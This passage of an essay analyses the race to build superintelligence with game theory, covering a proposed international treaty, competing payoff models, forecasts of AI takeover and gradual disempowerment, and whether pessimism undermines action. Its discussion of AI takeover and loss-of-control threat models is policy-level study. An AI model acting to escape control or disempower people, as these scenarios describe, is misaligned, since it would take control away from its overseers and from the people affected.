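In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, published the most detailed attempt to combine these levers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

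The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would be strict even by 2025 standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than that of 16 H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

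| Provision | Lever | Cost or weakness the authors concede |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training runs | Defines racing so that inspectors can recognise it | The world forgoes useful AI, and nobody knows what scale is dangerous |
| Finding existing chips, tracking new ones and inspecting their use | Monitoring | Inspections may leak secrets, and governments could abuse their control over chips |
| Limits on research, checked through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers | Keeps monitoring effective | Banning research is normally a bad idea |
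| Export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of a project | Penalties | It is hard to predict whether these would stop a covert state project |
| Security and access to AI infrastructure for members | Changed payoffs | Reluctant states may need sanctions as well |
| A halt by both powers, each able to verify the other's | Conditional commitment | The United States gives up its lead |
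| Small first steps that build up to the full agreement | Repeated play | More chips spread and the technology may change in the meantime |

Scher and colleagues also expect costs to industry and financial markets. They believe that the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when they wrote, but they say that the political will didn't exist. (Who would supply that will is a separate problem from whether the levers would work.)

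The monitoring depends on the restriction on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, barely above the level at which monitoring begins. If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen of them would need about two years for the original run and nine days for the later one. Inspectors could count every large cluster of chips correctly and still miss the later run. A single discovery could also weaken monitoring as much as several years of steady progress. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brought a sevenfold saving.

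So the treaty has to monitor people's research as well as their use of computers. The paper estimates that relatively few people have the relevant skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands, and proposes using interviews and whistleblowers to learn what they are working on. This will probably detect a smaller share of violations than counting chips, because developing a new algorithm doesn't require a factory or a power station. It also accounts for some of the authoritarian risk that the paper acknowledges, though the paper argues that an uncontrolled race carries more.

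The penalty needed to deter racing depends on what governments think they would win. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage might value racing alone at 100 instead of 5. With detection at 90%, the penalty would then have to exceed about 108. If the coalition instead shut down any project it found, leaving the racer with nothing, racing would be worth 100(1 − *d*), and detection would have to be above 97% to make pausing better. Ordinary economic sanctions seem unlikely to deter such a government, which is presumably why the draft also allows members to disrupt a project.

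The danger described in the paper makes the problem easier, because if winning kills the winner, a government gains nothing by continuing while others stop. Governments that all believed this would mainly need to know that the others had stopped. The penalties are for governments that don't believe it, or that come to doubt it later. Persuading a government of the danger is therefore also a lever, because it changes the payoffs the government thinks it faces.

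The draft leaves AI chips in existence so that people can keep using today's systems. It acknowledges that this could let a country move quickly if it broke the agreement, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more. It also acknowledges that leaders might one day suspect a covert project and have to choose between tolerating the risk and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. The fear gap would then reopen, and each government's choice would depend on how far it trusted its inspectors.

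## Is the AI race a trap of the kind people say it is?

Which intervention would work depends on which game the racers are in, and the payoffs in the earlier tables were invented. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, philosophy teacher Vaughn Papenhausen derives the payoffs from what each side would win, how bad a catastrophe would be and how likely one is.

### A model that includes the danger

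Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, nothing happens and both get 0. A side that wins with an aligned system, meaning one that does what its makers intend, gains *W*, and its rival loses *W*. But the winner loses control of its system with probability *p*, the risk if built, and the resulting catastrophe costs both sides *D*. When both sides build, each has an even chance of finishing first, so winning and losing cancel out on average and only the danger remains. The payoffs for one side are:

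| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* |
| **Build** | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | −*pD* |

If the rival builds, building beats pausing by (1 − *p*)*W*. This is the fear gap, and it stays open unless catastrophe is certain. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0 and building is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, so the temptation gap closes when

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

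The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this crossover and a stag hunt above it. The crossover is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

Suppose winning the race is worth 10 and a catastrophe is worth −90. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, building alone is worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, and each side builds whatever the other does. If the risk is 20%, building alone is worth 8 − 18 = −10, so a side does better to pause if its rival has paused. But if the rival builds, a side gets −18 by building and −26 by pausing, so it does better to build.

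So a higher risk, surprisingly, makes an agreement easier to sustain, because the catastrophe also hits the side that causes it. Raising *p* makes cheating on a pause less profitable and leaves the value of the pause itself at 0. It also lowers the confidence each side needs in the other. In this model, pausing is the better choice when the chance that the rival will pause exceeds (1 − *p*)*W*/*pD*. With the same numbers, that threshold is 81% at a risk of 12%, 44% at a risk of 20%, and 11% at a risk of 50%. Just past the crossover, the threshold is close to 100%, so an agreement there is possible but very fragile.

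Papenhausen was answering Hunter Ash, who had argued that nuclear deterrence offers no model for restraint in AI. Ash's reason was that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, and the loser gets no chance to retaliate. Ash concluded that deterrence would fail unless P(doom) was "well north of 50%". In the model, the crossover is that high only if extinction is no worse than victory is good. Papenhausen considers nine times as bad a conservative figure and 99 times a plausible one. Papenhausen instead compares AI to the first atomic bomb, which some of the people working on it feared might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They calculated that the chance was small, but if it had been large enough, an agreement not to build the bomb would have been a stag hunt.

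The harm a victorious rival would do doesn't affect the crossover, because a side suffers it only if the rival builds, but it does affect how much confidence a side needs. If losing the race were as bad as extinction, a loss of 90 instead of 10, the confidence each side needs at a 20% risk would rise from 44% to 80%. Ash's fear of losing therefore can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make cooperation in the stag hunt much harder.

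If losing is less bad than winning is good, and the risk is low, both sides may prefer a race to a joint pause. Game theorists call this a deadlock. With a loss of 2 and the other numbers unchanged, it occurs when the risk is below about 4%. The racers in a deadlock aren't in a trap, since both are getting what they want, although everyone else is still exposed to the danger.

### What the model leaves out

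Papenhausen assumes that the first superintelligence determines the outcome, because it can defeat or prevent any later one. Papenhausen also assumes that the two sides choose only once and agree about *p*, *W* and *D*. Relaxing the first assumption can strengthen the case for an agreement. Papenhausen notes that if the losing side's misaligned system could still cause a catastrophe, pausing might be the best choice at high enough risks, whatever the rival did.

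A pause also has no downside in the model. People who expect superintelligence to cure diseases would object, as would those who think safety researchers need more capable systems to study. If a joint pause lowered each side's payoff by 5, the crossover in the example would rise from 10% to 15%.

The most doubtful assumption may be that a lone builder runs the same risk as a builder in a race. A side whose rival has paused has time to be careful. Suppose the risk is 20% in a race but only 5% for a lone builder. Building alone is then worth 5 again, so each side is again tempted to build while the other pauses. A side that pauses while its rival builds loses 14, which is less than the 18 each side loses in a race, so this is a game of chicken. One of the most common arguments against racing is that haste makes AI more dangerous. If so, a joint pause is more valuable but may also be harder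 to keep.

### Competing models

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, but they don't estimate the risk of losing control. They start from two premises that people use to argue that the United States should race: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival. They argue that these same premises make racing dangerous. A system powerful enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent would give rivals a reason to attack before anyone finished it. If the system escaped control, its developer would be in as much danger as everyone else. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

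In the illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state therefore does best to hold back if its rival does, but this depends on racing alone being worth so little. A state that wants only to survive gains little more from winning than from a joint halt, and racing exposes it to all three dangers. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake might value racing alone at more than 10, and would then be in a prisoner's dilemma.

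Katzke and Futerman also describe how a state that cares only about survival might decide to build an AI system. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it regards Chinese domination and loss of control as equally bad, it will build. But if inspections reduced the 20% to 5%, the same reasoning would lead it to stop.

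At RAND, an American research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that can each develop AGI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay an extra cost *c* for the added danger. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates still has a chance *x* of finishing first, though this is below one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

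(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. If first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20 and *x* is 30%, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. Both countries accelerate when *c* is below 16, but when *c* is above 16 the game has the same two equilibria as a stag hunt. Despite its title, the report finds a prisoner's dilemma only under certain conditions.

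This result depends on the assumption that one of the two countries is certain to build AGI. Neither can prevent this, so only the extra danger from haste affects their choice. A government could think AGI is extremely dangerous and still be in this prisoner's dilemma if it thought that going slower would make AGI only slightly safer.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race in which the countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Suppose each country commits to one pace for the whole race and *c* is 10, so that accelerating alone brings a net gain of 6 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, cooperation holds when a country earns at least 0.67 more per round from joint restraint than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 6 more. Cooperation is therefore harder when AGI is likely to arrive sooner. It isn't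 obvious that restraint would earn more at all, since a country with better AI might well expect to sell more of it.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) present the most optimistic model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, arguing that a moratorium could be in a state's own interest. The model has two states, which may be unequally matched. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on expert surveys. Depending on the payoffs, both states race, both pause, or they face a stag hunt. In a fourth case, the leading state pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the other races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

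The result depends mainly on how bad losing control would be compared with the value of a safe win. An influential earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that the harm couldn't exceed that value. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each does better by pausing, whatever the other does. Between those figures, they are in a stag hunt. If winning brings only 70% of the advantage, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

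But under a "moratorium" in these equations, states that pause still develop superintelligence, with perfect safety, and one of them still wins. With the first set of numbers, a state that pauses has an 18% chance of beating a rival that races. This makes pausing much more attractive than a real halt would be, so the model is better evidence that states might agree to develop AI carefully than that they might agree to stop.

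Grace offers no payoffs, but raises a problem that comes before any of these models. The fact that people are racing doesn't prove that it is in their interest. Chess champions might play chess very hard at an event where all the prizes were for checkers. Grace compares the AI companies to cities each hauling a wooden horse through their own gates to keep ahead of their enemies, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The argument assumes that the prize and the danger are inseparable and that nobody can reliably check inside first. A city that was confident about its horse would still pull it in. The argument is a good reason to doubt that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't establish that the race is a stag hunt.

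The formal models differ less than their titles suggest. Holding back means building nothing in Papenhausen's model and in Katzke and Futerman's, building more slowly in RAND's, and building with perfect safety in the model by Roussel and colleagues. In all of them, over a wide range of payoffs, a side that expects its rival to race should race too, so the race can be a trap. Their conclusions differ on whether a joint pause would hold once both sides had begun it.

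### What does the winner get?

Each model also includes a value for winning, and the smaller that value is, the lower the risk at which a joint pause becomes an equilibrium. If victory in Papenhausen's example were worth 2 instead of 10, the crossover would fall from 10% to about 2%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. The case rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who gets that power, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. They first grant all four and argue that racing would still be too dangerous. They then question the second assumption, because a country might build AGI first and still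 be unable to dominate its rivals. They also question the fourth, because no opponent is certain to race and a country can influence what its opponent does, though they accept that racing might be justified if an opponent were certain to race.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson make the fullest case that a lead wouldn't last. AI development has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing in the space race. Knowledge about AI also spreads quickly. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, and kept quiet about its methods. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers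 of a rival's model. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas advances in AI spread through papers, products and people who change jobs. They argue that the only lasting way to win an AI arms race would be to use a temporary lead to conquer or permanently disable the other side, and they think politicians who want that should say so.

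If they are right, one round probably won't decide everything, and the threat of racing later could sustain a pause even in a prisoner's dilemma. Falling behind would be less frightening, because a country could catch up by copying. But leaks would let more groups build dangerous systems, so a pause would have to cover more groups.

The main exception is AI that improves itself. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would give the leader a lasting advantage, because technologies usually show diminishing returns and chips and electricity would become bottlenecks. Their evidence is weaker here, since it comes mostly from periods when people did nearly all the research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which also opposes racing, says that the large role of AI agents in writing AI companies' code is arguably an early stage of self-improvement.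 It cites an estimate that AI might bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a four-month lead would be worth more than three years of ordinary progress. That might still not be enough to defeat a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the paper also cites, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle against the countermeasures available to a country protecting its nuclear weapons.

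### What if leaders don't see the danger?

This may not matter if leaders think the risk is low or care a great deal about winning. Governments act on the payoffs they believe they face, so a race that an analyst models as a stag hunt may be a prisoner's dilemma to the people making the decision.

Some American officials talk as though the AI race is such a trap. Arbel and Tokson report that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also suggest that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because policymakers have no experience of it. A leader who did so would put *p* near zero, but would also have little reason to expect a decisive victory and might see AI as an ordinary contest over industry and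 weapons.

Papenhausen replies that most of the people with power over AI do take the danger seriously, and notes that even Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control. The heads of most of the leading Western companies signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hassabis has called the risk "definitely non-zero", and Amodei and Musk have put it at 10% or more. But if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a risk of exactly 10% is at the crossover, and pausing makes sense only if the rival is nearly certain to pause too. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, a 9% chance that the rival will pause is enough. So we can't tell which game an executive is in from their p(doom) alone, even if we read it as a risk if built.

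Victory may also be worth more to executives than to the countries they live in. A commenter on Papenhausen's essay pointed out that someone who expects superintelligence to end ageing may believe a fast race will decide whether they die or live more or less for ever. For that person, victory might be as good as extinction is bad, which would put the crossover at 50%. Papenhausen doubts that government leaders think this way, but accepts that the heads of AI companies might.

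Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing. They cite opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, and an order by President Biden that required developers to share the results of safety tests. But Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office. Governments can also become less worried about the danger, and an agreement meant to last for decades would have to survive changes of leader.

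It would also have to survive disagreement about the risk, which the formal models leave out. Suppose, in the earlier example, that one government puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%. The second values building alone at 5 and will build whatever the first does. The first would rather both paused, but if it knows what the second believes, it builds too, because −18 is better than −26, so a single unconvinced government is enough to start the race. An expected penalty above 5 would deter the second government, whereas a government that saw no danger would need a penalty above 10.

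Each side may also trust itself more than its rival. Grace's 2023 TIME article describes the worry that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one will decide the future. Suppose each government puts the risk from its own system at 5% and the risk from its rival's at 20%. Building alone is then worth 5, and letting the rival build alone is worth −26. A race gives an even chance of each, or −10.5 on average. Both governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each thinks the other's system is dangerous enough to be worth stopping. More evidence of the rival's recklessness wouldn't change this, because to escape the dilemma they would need to believe that their own systems were dangerous too.

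## Can someone diagnose a trap and also expect failure?

Some of the strongest advocates of a way out of the AI race don't expect the world to take it. A critic may suspect that their diagnosis is really a prediction of failure, with advice added. Whether that is fair depends on what they expect and why.

### Who expects failure

Yudkowsky, who is among the most pessimistic writers on AI, wrote in a 2023 article for TIME that if somebody builds a superhuman AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. That prediction depends on such an AI being built. The philosopher Torres, who quotes the article, also reports that Yudkowsky puts the probability of annihilation above 95%, with no condition attached. In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said that a sane planet would shut AI development down and work on making people smarter.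 He didn't expect that to happen, and said, "I think we are all going to die."

If Yudkowsky puts the overall probability of extinction above 95%, he must think a treaty that works has less than a 5% chance, because all the ways of surviving share the remaining 5%. He campaigns for one anyway, as does his co-author, Soares. In 2024 MIRI, the institute where both men work, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research.

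Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gives lower, conditional figures. On 9 November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would lower the risk by sharply slowing development, but he thought it would remain exceptionally high even then. The subtitle of Wells's article, "AI will probably kill most of us", leaves out the condition about the speed of development.

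In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a week later, Christiano said he thought the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said of the algorithm work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Better security now would make it easier to slow down later, he argues, because otherwise somebody could steal a company's far more powerful system and continue the work.

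This is a diagnosis, since it names an obstacle to restraint and a way to remove it. Christiano doesn't say how likely the companies are to follow his advice. Mowshowitz (2026) adds his own forecast in his summary of the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, where he says a significant slowdown seems unlikely.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that happens without an AI takeover. In this scenario, companies, governments and cultures keep replacing people with AI because those that refuse lose out to the rest, until people have no real influence over any of them. The paper concedes that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this, but states in its conclusion that "it is currently possible to intervene".

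One of its authors, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that he put the probability of doom by 2100 at 70% to 80%, because "we're up against competition". By doom he meant a world that had lost almost everything he values, whether or not people were dead. He said his figure would fall to 5% or 10% if he thought it would be good for competition to flourish among whatever beings replaced us. So two people could expect the same future and report very different probabilities of doom.

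Few of these numbers come from a calculation. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Even a perfectly calibrated number would leave out most of what someone needs to know to decide whether to act.

### What the overall number hides

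Let *u* be the chance that people use the levers, *f*₁ the chance of failure if they do, and *f*₀ the chance of failure if they don't. The overall probability of failure is then

*uf*₁ + (1 − *u*)*f*₀.

Two forecasters could both arrive at 83%:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people use the levers | 10% | 50% |
| Failure if they use them | 20% | 80% |
| Failure if they don't | 90% | 86% |
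| Overall probability of failure | 83% | 83% |
| The same, if use becomes ten points more likely | 76% | 82.4% |

The forecaster in case A thinks the levers are powerful but people will probably neglect them. In case B, there is a 50% chance that people will use the levers, but they barely work. A campaign that made people ten percentage points more likely to use the levers would cut the probability of failure by 7 points in case A and by 0.6 points in case B. If people were certain to use them, the chance of failure would be 20% in case A and still 80% in case B.

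If someone says only "83%", we can't tell whether their diagnosis is worth anything. If either forecaster is a fatalist, it's the one in case B, who has much less reason to work for cooperation despite expecting much more of it.

A diagnosis can be very useful even when the overall probability of failure is very high. Suppose failure is 99% likely without a treaty and 10% likely with one, and the treaty has a 3% chance. The overall probability of failure is then about 96%, in the range that Torres reports for Yudkowsky, but each percentage point added to the treaty's chance raises the chance of survival by nearly one point.

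People's overall estimates do respond to political news. Carl Feynman, an AI engineer, told the interviewer Liron Shapira that he lowered his p(doom) after a number of prominent people signed a statement against building superintelligence. The statement made him think people were more likely to refrain from building such machines, even though it didn't make the machines themselves any safer. He called the movement very preliminary.

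The split can mislead because *f*₀ − *f*₁ measures what the levers achieve only if the levers cause the difference. Suppose one future in ten is a cautious one, in which companies are careful anyway and governments also sign a treaty. If failure is 20% likely in cautious futures and 90% likely in the others, whether or not governments sign, the numbers are the same as in case A, but the treaty does nothing. A forecaster therefore has to ask what would happen if governments signed a treaty in a world otherwise like ours, not just how well things go in the worlds where they sign.

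How far anyone can move *u* also matters. If a year of campaigning makes the treaty a hundredth of a point more likely, it reduces the probability of failure in case A by 0.007 points. That may still be worth a year of someone's life when the stakes are this high. But if no one can move *u* at all, campaigning for the treaty is useless, however much the treaty itself would reduce the risk.

### The idle argument

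Cicero's *On Fate* (44 BC) records an ancient Greek argument for doing nothing. According to the argument, if you are ill, fate has settled whether you will recover. The outcome will be the same whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Philosophers called this the idle argument, or the lazy argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate and still rejected the conclusion. He thought the mistake was in the words "whether or not". If fate has settled that Laius will have a son, it doesn't follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If fate has settled that Milo will wrestle at Olympia, he still can't wrestle without an opponent. Some events happen only together with others, and you may recover only if you call the doctor.

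The idle argument assumes that *f*₁ equals *f*₀. A person who hears "83%" and concludes that a treaty would be pointless makes the same assumption, which is badly wrong in case A.

But Chrysippus thought fate had also settled whether you would call the doctor. His reply is enough to answer someone who says nothing would help. It is weaker against someone who says a treaty would save us but governments won't sign it, since on that view the treaty is like a doctor nobody will call.

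### Can you predict your own choice?

Philosophers disagree about whether people can assign probabilities to their own choices while they are still making them. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that decision theory should not include such probabilities, and Isaac Levi summarized the point as "deliberation crowds out prediction."

One of their reasons is that the odds you would accept on something, a standard measure of how likely you think it is, work poorly for your own choices. If somebody offers you $1,000 to go to the gym tonight, you can win by going, so your answer shows how much you want $1,000 and little about how likely you thought you were to go. Levi also argued that if you are already certain you won't do something, it is no longer one of your options. A rational person who knew which option was best, and knew she was rational, would be certain of her choice before making it and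 would have nothing left to decide.

Alan Hájek defends the opposite view in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He replies that if a bet disturbs what it is supposed to measure, the bet is a bad instrument, but there may still be something to measure. People also have a lot of evidence about themselves. A smoker who has failed to quit five times has good reason to doubt the sixth attempt, even while deciding whether to make it.

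Hájek seems right that people can make such predictions. But the dispute matters less than it might appear to for a choice between two actions, because the decision depends on what would follow from each action, not on how likely one is to take it.

Suppose company A thinks there is a 60% chance that company B will pause if A does. An outside analyst who agrees, but thinks A has only a 10% chance of pausing, will put the chance of a joint pause at 6%. The analyst may well be right. But if A's chief executive cites the 6% as a reason to race, they are treating the company's own choice as something outside its control. The relevant figure for A's decision is the 60% chance of a joint pause if A pauses.

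The difference between the two figures shrinks as the number of actors grows. In a legislature of a hundred members, one vote rarely decides anything, so each member's forecast for a bill will be almost the same as an outsider's. Each can honestly say that the bill will fail whatever they do. Yet nothing except their votes will decide it. What each member treats as information about other people is, for the legislature as a whole, a description of its own choice. (Announcing the forecast may also change the votes.)

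Pessimism about the race means different things depending on who expresses it. When Yudkowsky says that governments won't halt AI development, he is predicting what other people will do, so he can campaign for a halt while expecting to lose without contradicting himself. When Amodei calls a pause infeasible, he is partly predicting what his own company will do. He can forecast China's behaviour, but he has a responsibility to decide Anthropic's rather than just forecast it.

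### A rule for acting at bad odds

Someone can consistently diagnose a trap and expect failure, but they may still give up. Yudkowsky tried to address this in an essay he posted on LessWrong on 1 April 2022, which announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The title was a joke, but most of the essay was serious. Yudkowsky thought humanity was very unlikely to survive, and proposed that people judge a plan by how much it would improve the odds rather than by whether it would save the world.

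He measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Going from a 0.1% chance of survival to 0.2% adds about one bit, and so does going from 50% to 67%. He wrote that a project that doubles a chance so small that it still rounds to 0% is "helping humanity die with one additional information-theoretic bit of dignity".

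The rule guards against people who can't bear bad odds assuming whatever their plan needs because the plan would be hopeless otherwise. If a plan needs three unrelated assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, it applies to fewer than 3% of the futures we might face. Yudkowsky wanted people to keep working on the problem as they believed it to be. He also thought that desperate people did foolish and unethical things in the hope of a miracle, and that these usually made matters worse.

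Log odds also separate how much a measure helps from how bad things already are. Suppose two people disagree about p(doom) but agree that a treaty would triple the odds of survival. For one, the treaty would raise the chance of survival from 1% to about 3%, and for the other, from 17% to 38%.

But log odds are a poor thing to maximise when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a safe project gives humanity a 1% chance of survival, while a gamble gives it either 0.2% or 2%, each equally likely. The gamble gives a 1.1% chance on average, so it is better if we want to survive. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.64%, so someone who maximised dignity would choose the safe project. The measure is useful for comparing small improvements, but when it conflicts with the probability of survival, we should go by the probability.

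Many readers objected to the mood of the essay more than to its reasoning. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the bad odds and the goal for the sake of argument, but argues that the framing is depressing and therefore a poor way to pursue the goal. In card games, an out is a card that would let a losing player win, and playing to your outs means making the moves that would win if that card came. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* notes that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, even when some actions are better than others. They can try to change their psychology, their beliefs or their goal. Changing their psychology would be best but is very hard, and changing their beliefs to cheer themselves up makes those beliefs less accurate. Yudkowsky in effect changes the goal to one people can make progress on even if they lose.

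Playing to your outs has a drawback in case A. There is a 10% chance that governments use the levers and an 80% chance of survival if they do, so if the out is a treaty, it accounts for 8 of the 17 percentage points of survival. The other 9 points come from futures in which nobody uses the levers and people survive anyway. Someone who planned only for the treaty would neglect those futures, which make up more than half of the chance of survival.

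Both rules are addressed to someone who already believes that effort can change the odds. Neither gives a reason to think that it can.

### If competition binds governments too

The diagnostic reply holds only if someone can carry out the proposed remedies. If AI companies can't stop because their rivals would overtake them, governments may be unable to make them stop because they face rivals too. A diagnosis that blames competition for everything then implies that its own remedies will fail.

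The second-order problem is that creating and enforcing a lever is itself a collective task, which each party would rather leave to the others. Suppose twenty governments could set up an inspectorate to escape a prisoner's dilemma, and each contribution costs the government that makes it 1.5 and is worth 0.1 to every one of the twenty. If all of them contribute, each receives 2 and pays 1.5, for a net gain of 0.5. But each government gets only 0.1 back from its own contribution, so it does better to contribute nothing, whatever the others do. Setting up the inspectorate is therefore a prisoner's dilemma too.

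Toshio Yamagishi tested a small version of the problem in *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986), using 48 groups of four people. The players decided how much of their money to give to a common benefit. In some groups they could also pay into a fund that fined whoever gave least. People paid into the fund, although a selfish player would have given nothing to it or to the common benefit. Cooperation rose when the fines were substantial. The players who trusted others least were the most willing to pay for punishment, even though they gave less than the others when there was no fund.

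Yamagishi concluded from this experiment that people help to create a system of sanctions once they realise that voluntary cooperation won't work. Expecting companies to race if left to themselves is likewise a reason to support enforcement. But the players were pessimistic only about voluntary giving. They had no reason to doubt the fines, since they couldn't lobby the experimenter or threaten to relocate, as companies can when a government tries to regulate them.

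*Gradual Disempowerment* is about what happens when the enforcer can't be relied on. Governments look after citizens partly because they vote, and partly because they pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that gets these services from AI to one that is funded by oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with machines would remove that restraint.

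Using one institution to check another may only move the problem to the first. If AI takes most jobs, a government can tax the profits and share them out. But its citizens then depend on it for their income, and it no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect that most limits on AI's influence will be stopgaps. The more a limit makes people give up, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that keeps the limit may fall behind one that doesn't.

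Duvenaud was blunter in his conversation with Wiblin. He expected every politician to promise to protect people's jobs and none to have "viable policy levers" for slowing automation. He also expected competitive pressure to force any party that won power to disempower its own voters. If he is right, replacing a bad government, the usual remedy, won't help.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. An intervention that worked would be such an interruption. The assumption is legitimate in a story about what happens if nobody acts, but it isn't evidence that people are unable to interrupt the process.

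Governments already use competition as a reason not to regulate. The law professor Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Vice-President Vance warned a Paris summit in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. OpenAI told the American government in a submission that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri argues that such reasoning limits what governments attempt at home and reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". The first premise of the trap argument, that rivals won't stop, has therefore become a standard argument against the levers.

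Abiri also thinks the reasoning is mistaken, partly because leads in AI are short, as Arbel and Tokson also argue. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Clear rules can also help an industry by reducing uncertainty, and weak ones leave dangerous capabilities within reach of a country's enemies. If so, a government loses little by regulating alone and may gain. Its failure to regulate would then come from lobbying and bad arguments, which are formidable obstacles but not a prisoner's dilemma. This argument is most convincing for modest rules, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. A country would lose much more from a long halt to frontier development if its rivals didn't halt too.

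### Ways round the second-order problem

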